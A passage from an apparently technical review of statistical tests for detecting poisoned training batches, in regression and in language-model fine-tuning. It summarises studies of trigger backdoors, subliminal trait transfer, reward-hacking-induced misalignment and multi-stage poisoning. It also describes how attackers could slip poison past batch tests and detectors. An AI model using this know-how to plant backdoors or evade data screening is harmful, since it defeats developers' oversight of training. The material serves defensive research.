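The operator also needs a threshold that doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation. Zhang and colleagues set theirs from clean data held back from training. Wu and Apley note that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires far more than 1,000 such records. They instead refit the model many times to random resamples of the training data, so all of it can be used for training. This took 3.2 minutes for the oscillator network without parallel computing. The operator must still have the raw training records when setting the threshold.

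### Changes in the inputs alone

A batch may contain different kinds of people or vehicles while the relationship between covariates and outcome stays the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average score remains zero in this case if the regression is correct. But a test that assumes a fixed variance may raise an alarm because the score varies more. In a regression with a single slope, doubling the spread of the covariate would increase the false alarm rate from 5% to 33%. Estimating the variance from the new batch avoids this.

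If the model is wrong, a change in the inputs can move the average score too. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that the best-fitting line then depends on which input values occur. For linear regression, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states that the slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear.

Suppose the outcome is x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the reference batch, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting line is x − 1/6. The root-mean-square difference between the line and the true curve is only about 0.07, too small to notice in the noise. In a later batch, x lies between 1 and 2. Every record is genuine and the relationship hasn't changed, but the line is now too low by an average of 1, and a new fit would have a slope of 3. A test with 100 records would almost certainly reject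 the batch. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) warns of the same problem, since a linear model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range.

An attacker could exploit this by submitting only genuine records with x between 1 and 2, which would pull the slope towards 3. The test would probably flag the batch, but an operator who checked the individual records would find no errors and might conclude that the alarm was false.

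Comparing the inputs directly would help explain such an alarm, but separate averages for each covariate are not enough. *Models as Approximations I* calls the effects on the coefficients "virtually undiagnosable" from one-variable summaries when several covariates change together. The matrix X'X is more informative because it also records how pairs of covariates vary together.

### Which statistics would move

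The table summarises how each kind of poisoning affects four statistics when the test is of the mean and the screen is a simple regression.

| Poisoning | Average score | Variance of score | Input distribution | Rare-feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different coefficients throughout the batch | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Noisier outcomes around the same mean | No | Yes | No | No |
| False pattern in a combination of features, as in the seat belt example | No | No | No | No |
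| Genuine records from a chosen range | Only if the model is wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extreme inputs with outcomes on the fitted line | No | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Slightly, or not at all with compensating records | Slightly | Slightly | Yes |
| Backdoor with a combination of common features as trigger, plus compensating records | No | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| Same poisoning in the reference and the new batch | No | No | No | No |

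Cao and Wang's simulation with random outliers illustrates the last row, because every batch, including the first, contained outliers. With the ordinary loss at the 25% level, the intercept's mean squared error was 0.237 after 50 batches and still 0.218 after 500. That corresponds to an error of nearly 0.5, which more data from the same stream could not remove.

Two-sample tests that compare whole distributions can detect some of the other poisoning that a regression test misses. One common measure, the energy distance, is twice the average distance between a reference record and a new one, minus the average distance between two reference records and the average distance between two new ones. In the population, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can detect the false seat belt pattern if each record includes the outcome as well as the covariates.

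The test takes a lot of computation because it compares records in pairs. For two batches of 10,000, it needs about 200 million distances. The program can reuse these distances, but it must shuffle the records between the batches many times to find out how large the result would be by chance. The operator must also keep the raw reference records.

The random functions that Keriven and colleagues use in their change detector need less memory, since the program stores only the average of each function. But this again reduces the data to a fixed list of averages, so poisoning that changes none of them will pass. Keeping the functions secret would make it harder for an attacker to design such poisoning.

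A table of counts is enough when there are only a few yes-or-no features. In the seat belt example, comparing the four groups' injury counts with the 40% prediction gives a chi-squared statistic of 167, above the 5% threshold of 9.5. But with 20 such features, there are more than a million possible groups, and a batch of 10,000 records would leave almost all of them empty.

General tests are not very sensitive to rare records either. With a baseline of 10,000 records, Boniece and colleagues' condition requires the share of changed records to be much larger than 1%, and 1% is already four times the share of poisoned records in the backdoor example.

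Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no universal method can detect backdoors without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific settings. Counting how often suspected triggers appear is one way to use an assumption about the attacker.

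Running several tests together also requires stricter thresholds. With four tests at the 1.25% level, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5% or less, but the chance that the average-score test catches a shift of three standard errors falls from 85% to 69%.

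## How poisoned fine-tuning batches take effect

A batch test on a regression estimates how much a batch would change the model if the program trained on it now. Batches are harder to judge this way in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples), because some poisoned records have almost no effect until the model also trains on clean ones.

### Poison that needs clean data

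To create the German backdoor mentioned earlier, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned records contain no German. The same model without the German instruction produced the clean records by continuing lists for users with other names or no name. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on various mixtures of the two sets and asked these copies everyday questions.

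A copy of the model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. A copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and in English when it mentioned anyone else. The difference wasn't due to longer training, because repeating the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced German more than 4% of the time.

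With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at the same mixture, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain. The smaller model Gemma-3-4b-it showed the same pattern and reached 98.7% with its largest amount of clean data.

If the poisoned lists arrived as one batch, a count of names would expose them, because every one mentions Michael. In the full mixture, the count looks normal. Half of the 100,000 clean lists have no name and the rest are divided equally among ten names, so each name appears 5,000 times, as often as Michael. An operator would notice only by comparing the counts with an earlier reference in which Michael was rare.

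### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in three other settings. The results in the table are for Qwen3-8B, except those for the digits, which are for a small image classifier.

| Experiment | Poisoned records | Effect of poison alone | Clean records added | Effect of mixture, with trigger | Effect of mixture, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% | 0% |
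| 19th-century persona | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% | about 6% or less |
| Misaligned answers | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 6.7% | 776 | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% | 0.3% or less |

In the bird experiment, Michael asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one from an 1838 book, chosen because it has been out of use since the 19th century. In the clean records, other users get names from the same book that are still in use. After training on the mixture, the model often answered Michael's questions about unrelated subjects, such as technology or immigration, as if it were living in the 19th century. The true rates are probably lower than those in the table, because the language model used to judge the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a set of Gemma runs that the judge model had marked as 19th-century, and only 55.5%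 had a coherent persona.

The poisoned set uses 208 old bird names, each about three times. A rule that flags unfamiliar words after ten appearances would miss most of them, but it would catch the name Michael, which appears 600 times.

The misalignment experiment concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure used to grade it. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which means training on examples of reward hacking with an instruction that asks for it, hoping that the model will behave well without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on a mix of reward-hacking examples with such an instruction and the model's own answers with an ordinary instruction. The tasks in the examples were harmless, but the resulting model sometimes gave dangerous advice when it was given the reward-hacking instruction. For example, it told one user that a small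 child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine.

The increase to 15.7% is modest, and choosing the worst of five checkpoints raised all the rates slightly. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure, so poison alone, at 6.7%, had almost no effect. A count of system prompts would have changed, but an operator who had added the instruction deliberately would expect that. Under the ordinary instruction, the misalignment rate stayed about the same as before training.

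The poison in the digit experiment is the easiest for a batch test to detect. The poisoned images show digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The classifier had already learned to read these digits correctly, so the wrong labels would produce a large average score at its old parameters. When trained on the poison alone, the classifier misread patched digits from 0 to 4 but seldom misread other patched digits. With clean images of 0 to 4 in the mixture, it learned that the patch itself meant 7. When the same number of clean images of other digits was added instead, the error rate fell to 6.2%.

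The clean data must therefore resemble the poison, though the match need not be exact. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the effect to zero. Removing the users' names also eliminated it in all nine settings tested. In the reward-hacking experiment, however, general instruction data still raised misalignment, to 9.7% with one common dataset.

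### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The outcome is the amount of the trait in a record: 1 for a poisoned record and 0 for a clean one. A poisoned record has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), while a clean record has only the task. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean records, the program chooses the contributions of the two features, b_task and b_trig, to minimise

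$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The last two terms are the penalties, which keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. The first, a, is much smaller than c because a network represents the whole task more strongly than a single name, so a smaller weight change can alter its response to the task.

Because the task and the name always appear together in the poisoned records, those records alone determine only the sum of their contributions to the trait. The penalty assigns nearly all of that sum to the task, which is continuing a list of numbers. Ordinary questions don't involve this task, so the trait doesn't appear in the answers. In clean records, the task occurs without the trait, so only the name can explain the trait.

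At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both contributions are zero, so

$$n_p r=(a+n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

where r = 1 − b_task − b_trig is the part of the trait that the model fails to reproduce. With 5,000 poisoned records and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the solution is:

| Clean records | Contribution of the trigger | Contribution of the task | Not reproduced |
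|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

If the clean records only partly resemble the poisoned ones, each counts as a fraction q of a record. The trigger's contribution is then

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Unrelated data have q = 0 and have no effect. Even unlimited clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the attacker still needs enough poison. For a training set of fixed size, L is highest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q). This share is one half for a perfect match (q = 1). The observed peak at 30% would correspond to a q of about 0.18.

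Measurements inside Qwen3-8B are consistent with this explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far the German instruction shifts the original model's internal activity and how far fine-tuning shifted it in the same direction. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, prompts with the name Michael produced 14% of the instruction's shift and prompts with other names produced 7%, although the model answered all of them in English. In the model trained on the mixture, Michael produced 82% and other names about 4%. A test of internal activity might therefore detect poison before it changes any answers.

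The regression predicts almost no effect from 200,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, but in that case Gemma answered Michael in German every time. The regression also doesn't account for minibatches, the small random samples of training data used for each step. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones for the poisoning to work when each minibatch held 128 records, but those 500 had no effect when minibatches held 64 or fewer. Adding clean data also weakened the effect of 500 poisoned lists once each minibatch held, on average, less than one of them.

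### When the clean data arrive later

Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean records in the same training run, so their results don't directly show what happens when the clean data come after the poisoned data. The two-feature regression suggests that the effect of later clean data depends on what the pipeline retains from earlier training.

Suppose a pipeline processes the 5,000 poisoned records as one batch and the 100,000 clean records afterwards. After the poisoned batch, the trigger contributes only 0.03, so tests of the model would find almost nothing. If the pipeline keeps the sums X'X and X'y, the streamed update is exact and the order of arrival doesn't change the final model. The clean batches therefore raise the trigger's contribution to 0.76, forming the backdoor without another poisoned record. The stored sums retain the requirement that the two contributions add up to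 nearly 1 on the poisoned records, so when clean data lower one, the other has to rise.

Ordinary fine-tuning on only the newest batch doesn't keep these sums. The clean lists never contain the name Michael, so training on them reduces the task's contribution and leaves the trigger's at 0.03. But if the operator mixes old records into later batches, or periodically retrains the original model on everything accepted so far, the model again trains on the poisoned and clean data together.

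A batch's harm can therefore depend on clean batches that arrive later. This prediction comes from a simple regression and still needs testing on a language model. If it holds, checking each batch and the updated model when the batch arrives is not enough in any pipeline that reuses earlier data.

A screen that compares each batch with a running estimate might reject a clean batch instead of a poisoned one. After absorbing the poison, the regression predicts almost the full trait in every record with the same task, so a clean batch would look abnormal. A test against a fixed, clean reference would flag the poisoned batch. Both tests require the operator to measure the trait in the records, which is impossible to do by reading lists of numbers.

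In an older experiment, a clean batch did the damage directly. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, trained an image classifier and then slightly altered its incoming images for 1,000 updates. Accuracy stayed within a normal range, but the changes made the model so fragile that a single update on a clean batch then reduced its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without this preparation, one poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

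In that experiment the attacker knew the model's current parameters and altered every image during the preparation, so the result is close to a worst case. Monitoring accuracy would have given no useful warning before the collapse. Comparing the final batch with clean images would have found nothing wrong, because the batch was clean. A score test might have flagged it, since its gradient at the current parameters must have been unusually harmful. But discarding the batch would have left the fragile model in place, so the operator would have needed to restore a checkpoint from before the preparation.

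### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, the measure researchers had mainly used before. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

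Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned records were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply, after a trigger, with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, even when the amount of clean data increased a hundredfold.

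These results fit the two-feature regression better than they first appear to. For every poisoned record, the Llama training sets also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so they always included the contrast that makes the trigger informative. The clean data that Souly and colleagues varied were harmless instructions. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, even the smallest training set had about ten clean questions for every poisoned one.

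A fixed number of poisoned records is harder to detect in larger batches, as the earlier power calculation showed. Suppose 90 poisoned records arrive among 100,000, spread over 20 batches of 5,000. Each batch contains four or five, too few to be detected by a test of the average score or to trigger a rule that flags unfamiliar phrases after ten appearances. The phrase counts would total 90 across all batches, so the operator should keep cumulative counts even after deleting the records.

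The number of poisoned records needed also depends on when they appear in training. Poison spread evenly through the Llama training set worked best. When it came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean records afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. When it came last, 100 poisoned records were enough but 20 were not. Clean data erased the backdoor much more slowly when Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned records needed from 20 to 90.

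Later work also finds that the number of poisoned records matters, but that some attacks need many more of them. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor that makes the model secretly call a software tool. Fewer than 750 poisoned records never produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, but about 1,000 often did. With at most 3,181 clean records, those 1,000 were nearly a quarter or more of the training set, which is much easier for a batch test to detect than 90 in 100,000. Clean data also kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger, so an attacker who used more poisoned than clean data risked exposing it.

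For other attacks, the share of poisoned records matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 to mention a chosen subject more often. Mixing 2,000 poisoned records with 3,000 clean ones was as effective as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which is the same share. Their attack uses subtle signals in ordinary answers, whereas the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments openly shows the behaviour that the model is meant to learn. Clean data may compete more directly with a subtle signal.

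Complex behaviour may need more poison too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports single runs in which the attacker aimed to make the model misuse its tools. After all later training, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and on at most 1.4% of prompts when 0.01% or less was poisoned. Lowering the poisoned share of a given dataset also lowers the number of poisoned examples, so this result doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

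Unlike a backdoor, general damage to a model would show up in the average loss. In an ordinary smooth regression, a small share ε of poisoned data raises the average loss on clean data in proportion to ε². Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to language models also followed a power of ε, but the exponent was usually not a whole number and changed during training. They used larger shares of poisoned data than a backdoor attack would and didn't measure backdoors.

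### Records that show no sign of the trait

The number lists are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. A model told to love cats generated lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on those lists, another model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and answered with cat puns. The effect appeared in the large commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open model.

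An operator can't detect this kind of poison by reading the records. Clarke and colleagues discarded any reply that was not a list of five to ten whole numbers below 1,000, or that contained one of 13 numbers with strong cultural associations. The remaining lists still transmitted the trait. They must differ statistically from clean lists, or the model would have nothing to learn from them, but the difference may lie in combinations of numbers that an operator would not think to count. The earlier experiments transmitted the trait reliably only when both models started from the same parameters, so the most informative statistic may be the gradient of the model that is about to train on the batch.

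Researchers disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma also learned the German backdoor when they trained all its weights, which counts against that explanation. However, six of the nine runs that trained all the weights later lost the backdoor completely, while none of nine comparable LoRA runs did. The two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't settle whether LoRA is the cause.

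Clean data can also suppress a subliminal trait. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment without a trigger in which replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with records from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the effect. The two-feature regression would predict a change in this direction, because without a trigger the clean records contradict the only available explanation for the trait.

Subliminal signals are one way past a content check, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

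### Poison spread across training stages

Developers often train a chatbot in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer. The data for these stages may come from different suppliers, so an operator might test each stage separately.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages with the same trigger phrase to make models comply with harmful requests. Their supervised data had 24,500 records, including 4,500 refusals, and they replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they reversed the order of some pairs so that the worse answer appeared to be the better one. The results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs directly, were as follows for a model with 1.7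 billion parameters:

| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusals gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training appeared to remove the backdoor, but poisoned pairs could bring it back. The advantage of splitting the poison is small in the second and third rows. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of records.

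The evidence is stronger for a method called PPO, in which a separate model learns people's preferences and then scores the chatbot's answers during training. Poisoning only 2% of the refusals or only 5% of the preference pairs had almost no lasting effect, but doing both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the attack. Testing a small model could therefore miss a backdoor that would work in a larger one.

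Sanderson and colleagues found that a clean DPO stage between poisoned supervised fine-tuning and poisoned PPO largely suppressed the backdoor. Poison introduced during DPO persisted more strongly into PPO.

An average-score test would have little chance of detecting the supervised poison, because 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 records in 24,500. A content check could find the harmful answers. The reversed preference pairs are harder to spot by reading, because both answers were already in the data and only their order changed. But the trigger phrase appears in both datasets, so an operator who compared unfamiliar phrases across stages would have a better chance of finding it than one who tested each stage alone.

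## Batch tests for neural network fine-tuning

No published study appears to have applied the regression batch tests of Luo and colleagues or Cao and Wang to fine-tuning a language model. Their statistics can't be used directly. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of a single record has 7 billion entries, and the variance matrix that the tests divide by would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. The operator first has to summarize the model's response to a batch in a few numbers.

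The null hypothesis also has to change. In regression, the average score of a clean batch is close to zero because the reference coefficients already fit it. Developers fine-tune a language model to teach it something it doesn't yet do well, so even a clean batch has an average gradient that differs from zero. The test has to ask instead whether the new batch changes the model in the way that earlier clean batches did. Four kinds of statistic could replace the score:

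| Statistic | What goes in | What the program computes | Reference | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | The batch and the current model | The gradient of each record, reduced to a few numbers and averaged | The same numbers for clean batches | The reduction may discard the poison's effect, and new topics also change the gradient |
| Loss | The batch and the current model | The average prediction error | The loss on clean batches | Poison can have an ordinary loss |
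| Activations | A set of inputs and the model before and after training | The change in the numbers that its layers pass on | The change after clean training | The inputs may not evoke the poisoned behaviour |
| Parameter change | The batch and a copy of the model | The new parameters minus the old ones after a trial update | Trial updates on clean batches | Each clean example costs a training run, and most of the change is unrelated to poison |

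### Allowing for changes of topic

Suppose a program reduces each record's gradient to k numbers and averages them over the n records in a batch. Call the result g. Clean batches cover different topics, so their averages scatter around an overall mean m even when the batches are very large. A test that allows for this is

$$T=(g-m)^\top\left(\frac{S}{n}+B\right)^{-1}(g-m)$$

where S is the variance between records in the same batch and B is the variance between clean batches. Larger batches shrink the first term but not the second.

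Suppose a test tracks the batch average of one number, measured in units of that number's standard deviation across individual records. Differences in topic typically shift this average by 0.1, and poisoning shifts the average of a 10,000-record batch by the same amount. If every batch covered the same topic, the standard error would be 0.01, so the poisoned batch would stand out by ten standard errors. When topics vary, the standard error rises to about 0.1, and the poisoned batch stands out by only one. A test that ignored this variation between batches would flag about 85% of clean batches at the 5% level.

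The operator can estimate the size of B only from separate clean batches. Estimating it for 1,000 numbers takes more than 1,000 clean batches, however many records each batch holds. Using fewer numbers makes the test easier to calibrate but discards evidence. If clean gradients varied equally in a million directions, a random projection onto 1,000 of them would keep, on average, a thousandth of the noncentrality.

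Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, came closest to running a regression-style score test on a language model. They cite Microsoft's chatbot as a reason to monitor models that learn from conversation, but the model they tested was a much simpler topic model, in which a text moves between a few hidden states. They took subtitles from two polite television shows and two rude ones, joined the subtitles from pairs of seasons, and tested whether the model's parameters changed anywhere in the combined text.

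The test on all parameters detected all 32 changes between polite and rude shows. It also raised an alarm in 27 of the 32 pairs without such a change, which Liu and colleagues attribute to other differences, such as topic. At least three of those alarms came from a season joined to itself, so differences between shows do not explain all of them. A version that tested for changes in only a few parameters also detected all 32 changes, with 11 false alarms.

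Liu and colleagues compute their statistic by automatic differentiation, the technique training software uses to obtain gradients. They leave high-dimensional models with penalties to future research.

### Gradients of individual records

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use gradients to screen fine-tuning data for language models, but they score single records instead of batches. They look only at the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a record with T tokens, the gradient of this layer is the matrix

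$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-e_t)\,h_t^\top$$

where p_t holds the predicted probabilities, e_t marks the token that actually came next and h_t is the internal state at that position.

The program keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, then computes the 16 largest singular values. These measure how much of the matrix lies in each of 16 independent directions. If q_j is the share of the jth value in their sum, the record's score is

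$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}q_j\ln q_j$$

The score is 0 if only one direction contributes and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned records to score higher, because the model has to learn both the task and the response to the trigger from them. The program removes every record above a threshold, which it places in the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap. It therefore needs no trusted batch as a reference.

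Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor. With 10% of the records poisoned, it detected every poisoned record in all 16 combinations of dataset and backdoor, and no backdoor worked after the model was fine-tuned on the remaining records. It also detected every poisoned record when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, so a batch of 100,000 would take about 33 to 83 minutes.

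However, every poisoned answer contained the same malicious link, so the score may partly measure answer length. The gradient is a sum of one term per token, so it can't have more independent directions than there are tokens. If the loss includes only the answer's tokens, a clean answer of two tokens scores at most ln 2/ln 16 = 0.25. The same answer with a link of a dozen tokens added can score close to 1.

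Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to make the poisoned records look more normal. The attacker added ordinary sentences to the question and put part of the correct answer before the link. The program still caught every poisoned record, but the answers all ended with the full link, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of length. Poisoned number lists may be much harder to separate from clean ones of the same length.

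The choice of layer also matters. For several middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged almost every record, clean or poisoned. Gradients of the small set of LoRA weights also separated the two groups poorly, even though those are the weights that LoRA fine-tuning changes.

On four datasets with no poison, the program kept more than 99% of the records in three but only 89% in WebQA. An earlier method that clusters gradients kept 52% of WebQA. If the training questions changed from FreebaseQA, which is also clean, to WebQA, an operator tracking the share of flagged records in each batch would see it rise from 0.06% to 10.6%, which would look like an attack on a tenth of the records.

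### Loss on the batch

The average loss is the statistic that needs the least compute, because the program only has to run the model on the batch. A single number per record or batch is also easy to feed into CUSUM. But a model tends to have a higher loss on any unfamiliar topic, and an attacker can choose records with an ordinary loss.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) measures how much this second weakness matters. It studies world models, which are neural networks that predict the result of each possible action so that a robot or simulated agent can plan ahead. The paper's detector runs CUSUM on the current model's prediction errors along each recorded trajectory, with a threshold set on clean trajectories.

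The results below include the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Task | How close the poisoned data were to clean data | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | Less close | 0.864 | 40%, with 6% false alarms |
| Pushing an object | Very close | 0.509 | 8% |
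| Simulated walking | Very close | 0.520 | 10%, with 10% false alarms |

The detector did barely better than chance on the data closest to clean. A longer sum doesn't help if poisoning leaves the average prediction error unchanged.

The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study knew the model's parameters and altered up to 10% of the records. The researchers describe the detector as non-adaptive. They did not design the attack around CUSUM, but they did constrain the prediction errors that CUSUM adds up. The false-alarm rates come from clean trajectories of the same task, so they may not apply if the robot starts a new task.

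### Trial updates and rollback

A trial update measures the effect of a batch directly by training a copy of the model on the batch and comparing the copy with the original. After one small step of ordinary gradient descent, the parameter change is the average gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so it contains no more information than a score test. After many steps, the change also reflects how the records interact. Mixing trusted clean records into the trial might also expose poison that takes effect only alongside clean data.

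A full trial takes as much computation as the update, but the operator can keep the trained copy if it passes, so only rejected batches waste a training run. A smaller trial takes less. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a temporary classifier, trained on part of the data, that helps find words with a suspiciously strong influence on its answers. The operator removes the suspicious records, discards the classifier and trains the final model. The extra step adds 19% to 32% to fine-tuning time.

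*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) combines a trial update with a test of activations. In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another. Here an image classifier learns new classes in each task and keeps none of the old images, much like a pipeline that deletes its raw data. The attacker supplies a single task and corrupts its images, for example by blurring them, without access to the model or the other tasks.

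Even this crude attack can reduce accuracy on the other tasks in the sequence. In one experiment, the classifier learned ten classes in five tasks, and the attacker blurred the images of one of the two classes in the third task. Final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier classes and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When the classifier trained on all ten classes together, the same poison did not reduce accuracy on the other tasks' classes. Keeping a sample of 2,000 old images also prevented the damage to other tasks. The operator would see little sign of the attack in accuracy on the new task, because the validation images come from the same poisoned source.

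The defence has four steps:

1. The program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, before it trains on a new task.
2. After training, it runs the task's images through the old and new models and averages the activations in each layer.
3. It measures how far each layer's average has moved and adds up these distances from the first layer to the last.
4. If the total rises too steeply from layer to layer, it restores the checkpoint and skips the task.

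Pawlak and colleagues call this a task-vector test, although "task vector" usually means a change in parameters. They set the threshold by training on one clean task near the start of the sequence several times, each with a different random seed. The threshold therefore reflects the randomness of training, but not the differences between topics.

They tested the method on image tasks of ten classes each:

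| Threshold | Detected, all classes corrupted | Detected, half the classes corrupted | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value from the clean task | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The percentages are consistent with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones for each attack, although the paper states that only 8% of the tasks were poisoned. At the highest threshold, the program therefore flagged one of the 45 clean tasks. Every clean task introduced new classes, so this count includes changes of topic, but all the images came from one dataset.

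Corrupting half the classes was harder to detect than corrupting all of them, and it did more damage to later tasks. Pawlak and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it, and they don't report how much accuracy the rollback saves. The poisoned task was always the fourth in its sequence, and the program tested each task separately without combining evidence across tasks.

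### Activations before and after fine-tuning

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The method runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and takes the difference between the two sets of activations in a middle layer. It passes this difference through a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the original model's activations with a few features from a long list. It then drops the features that mostly reflect style and formatting. The score is the squared size of what remains, averaged over the prompts, and it is compared with the score after clean fine-tuning.

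Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into good advice, so that harmful advice made up 1% to 20% of the mix. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 at every share. For comparison, Parekh also looked for harmful answers after amplifying the differences between the two models' outputs, but this test detected nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%.

The gap is partly due to the small size of the output test, which used 30 prompts and counted a detection only if at least two answers (more than 5%) were harmful. A model that gave harmful answers at a true rate of 5% would go undetected more than half the time. A larger test might have found the poison earlier.

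The near-perfect separation also needs confirmation. At 1% contamination, the clean and poisoned scores differed by 3.28 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be 0.99, and Parekh's threshold of two standard deviations above the clean average would catch 90% of the poisoned models. Parekh reports catching all of them. A small number of runs could explain the difference, but Parekh reports only that there were multiple seeds. Parekh derived the stated false-alarm rate, below 2.5%, from the threshold rather than by counting alarms on clean models.

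Parekh also gives a formula for the smallest share that the method can detect:

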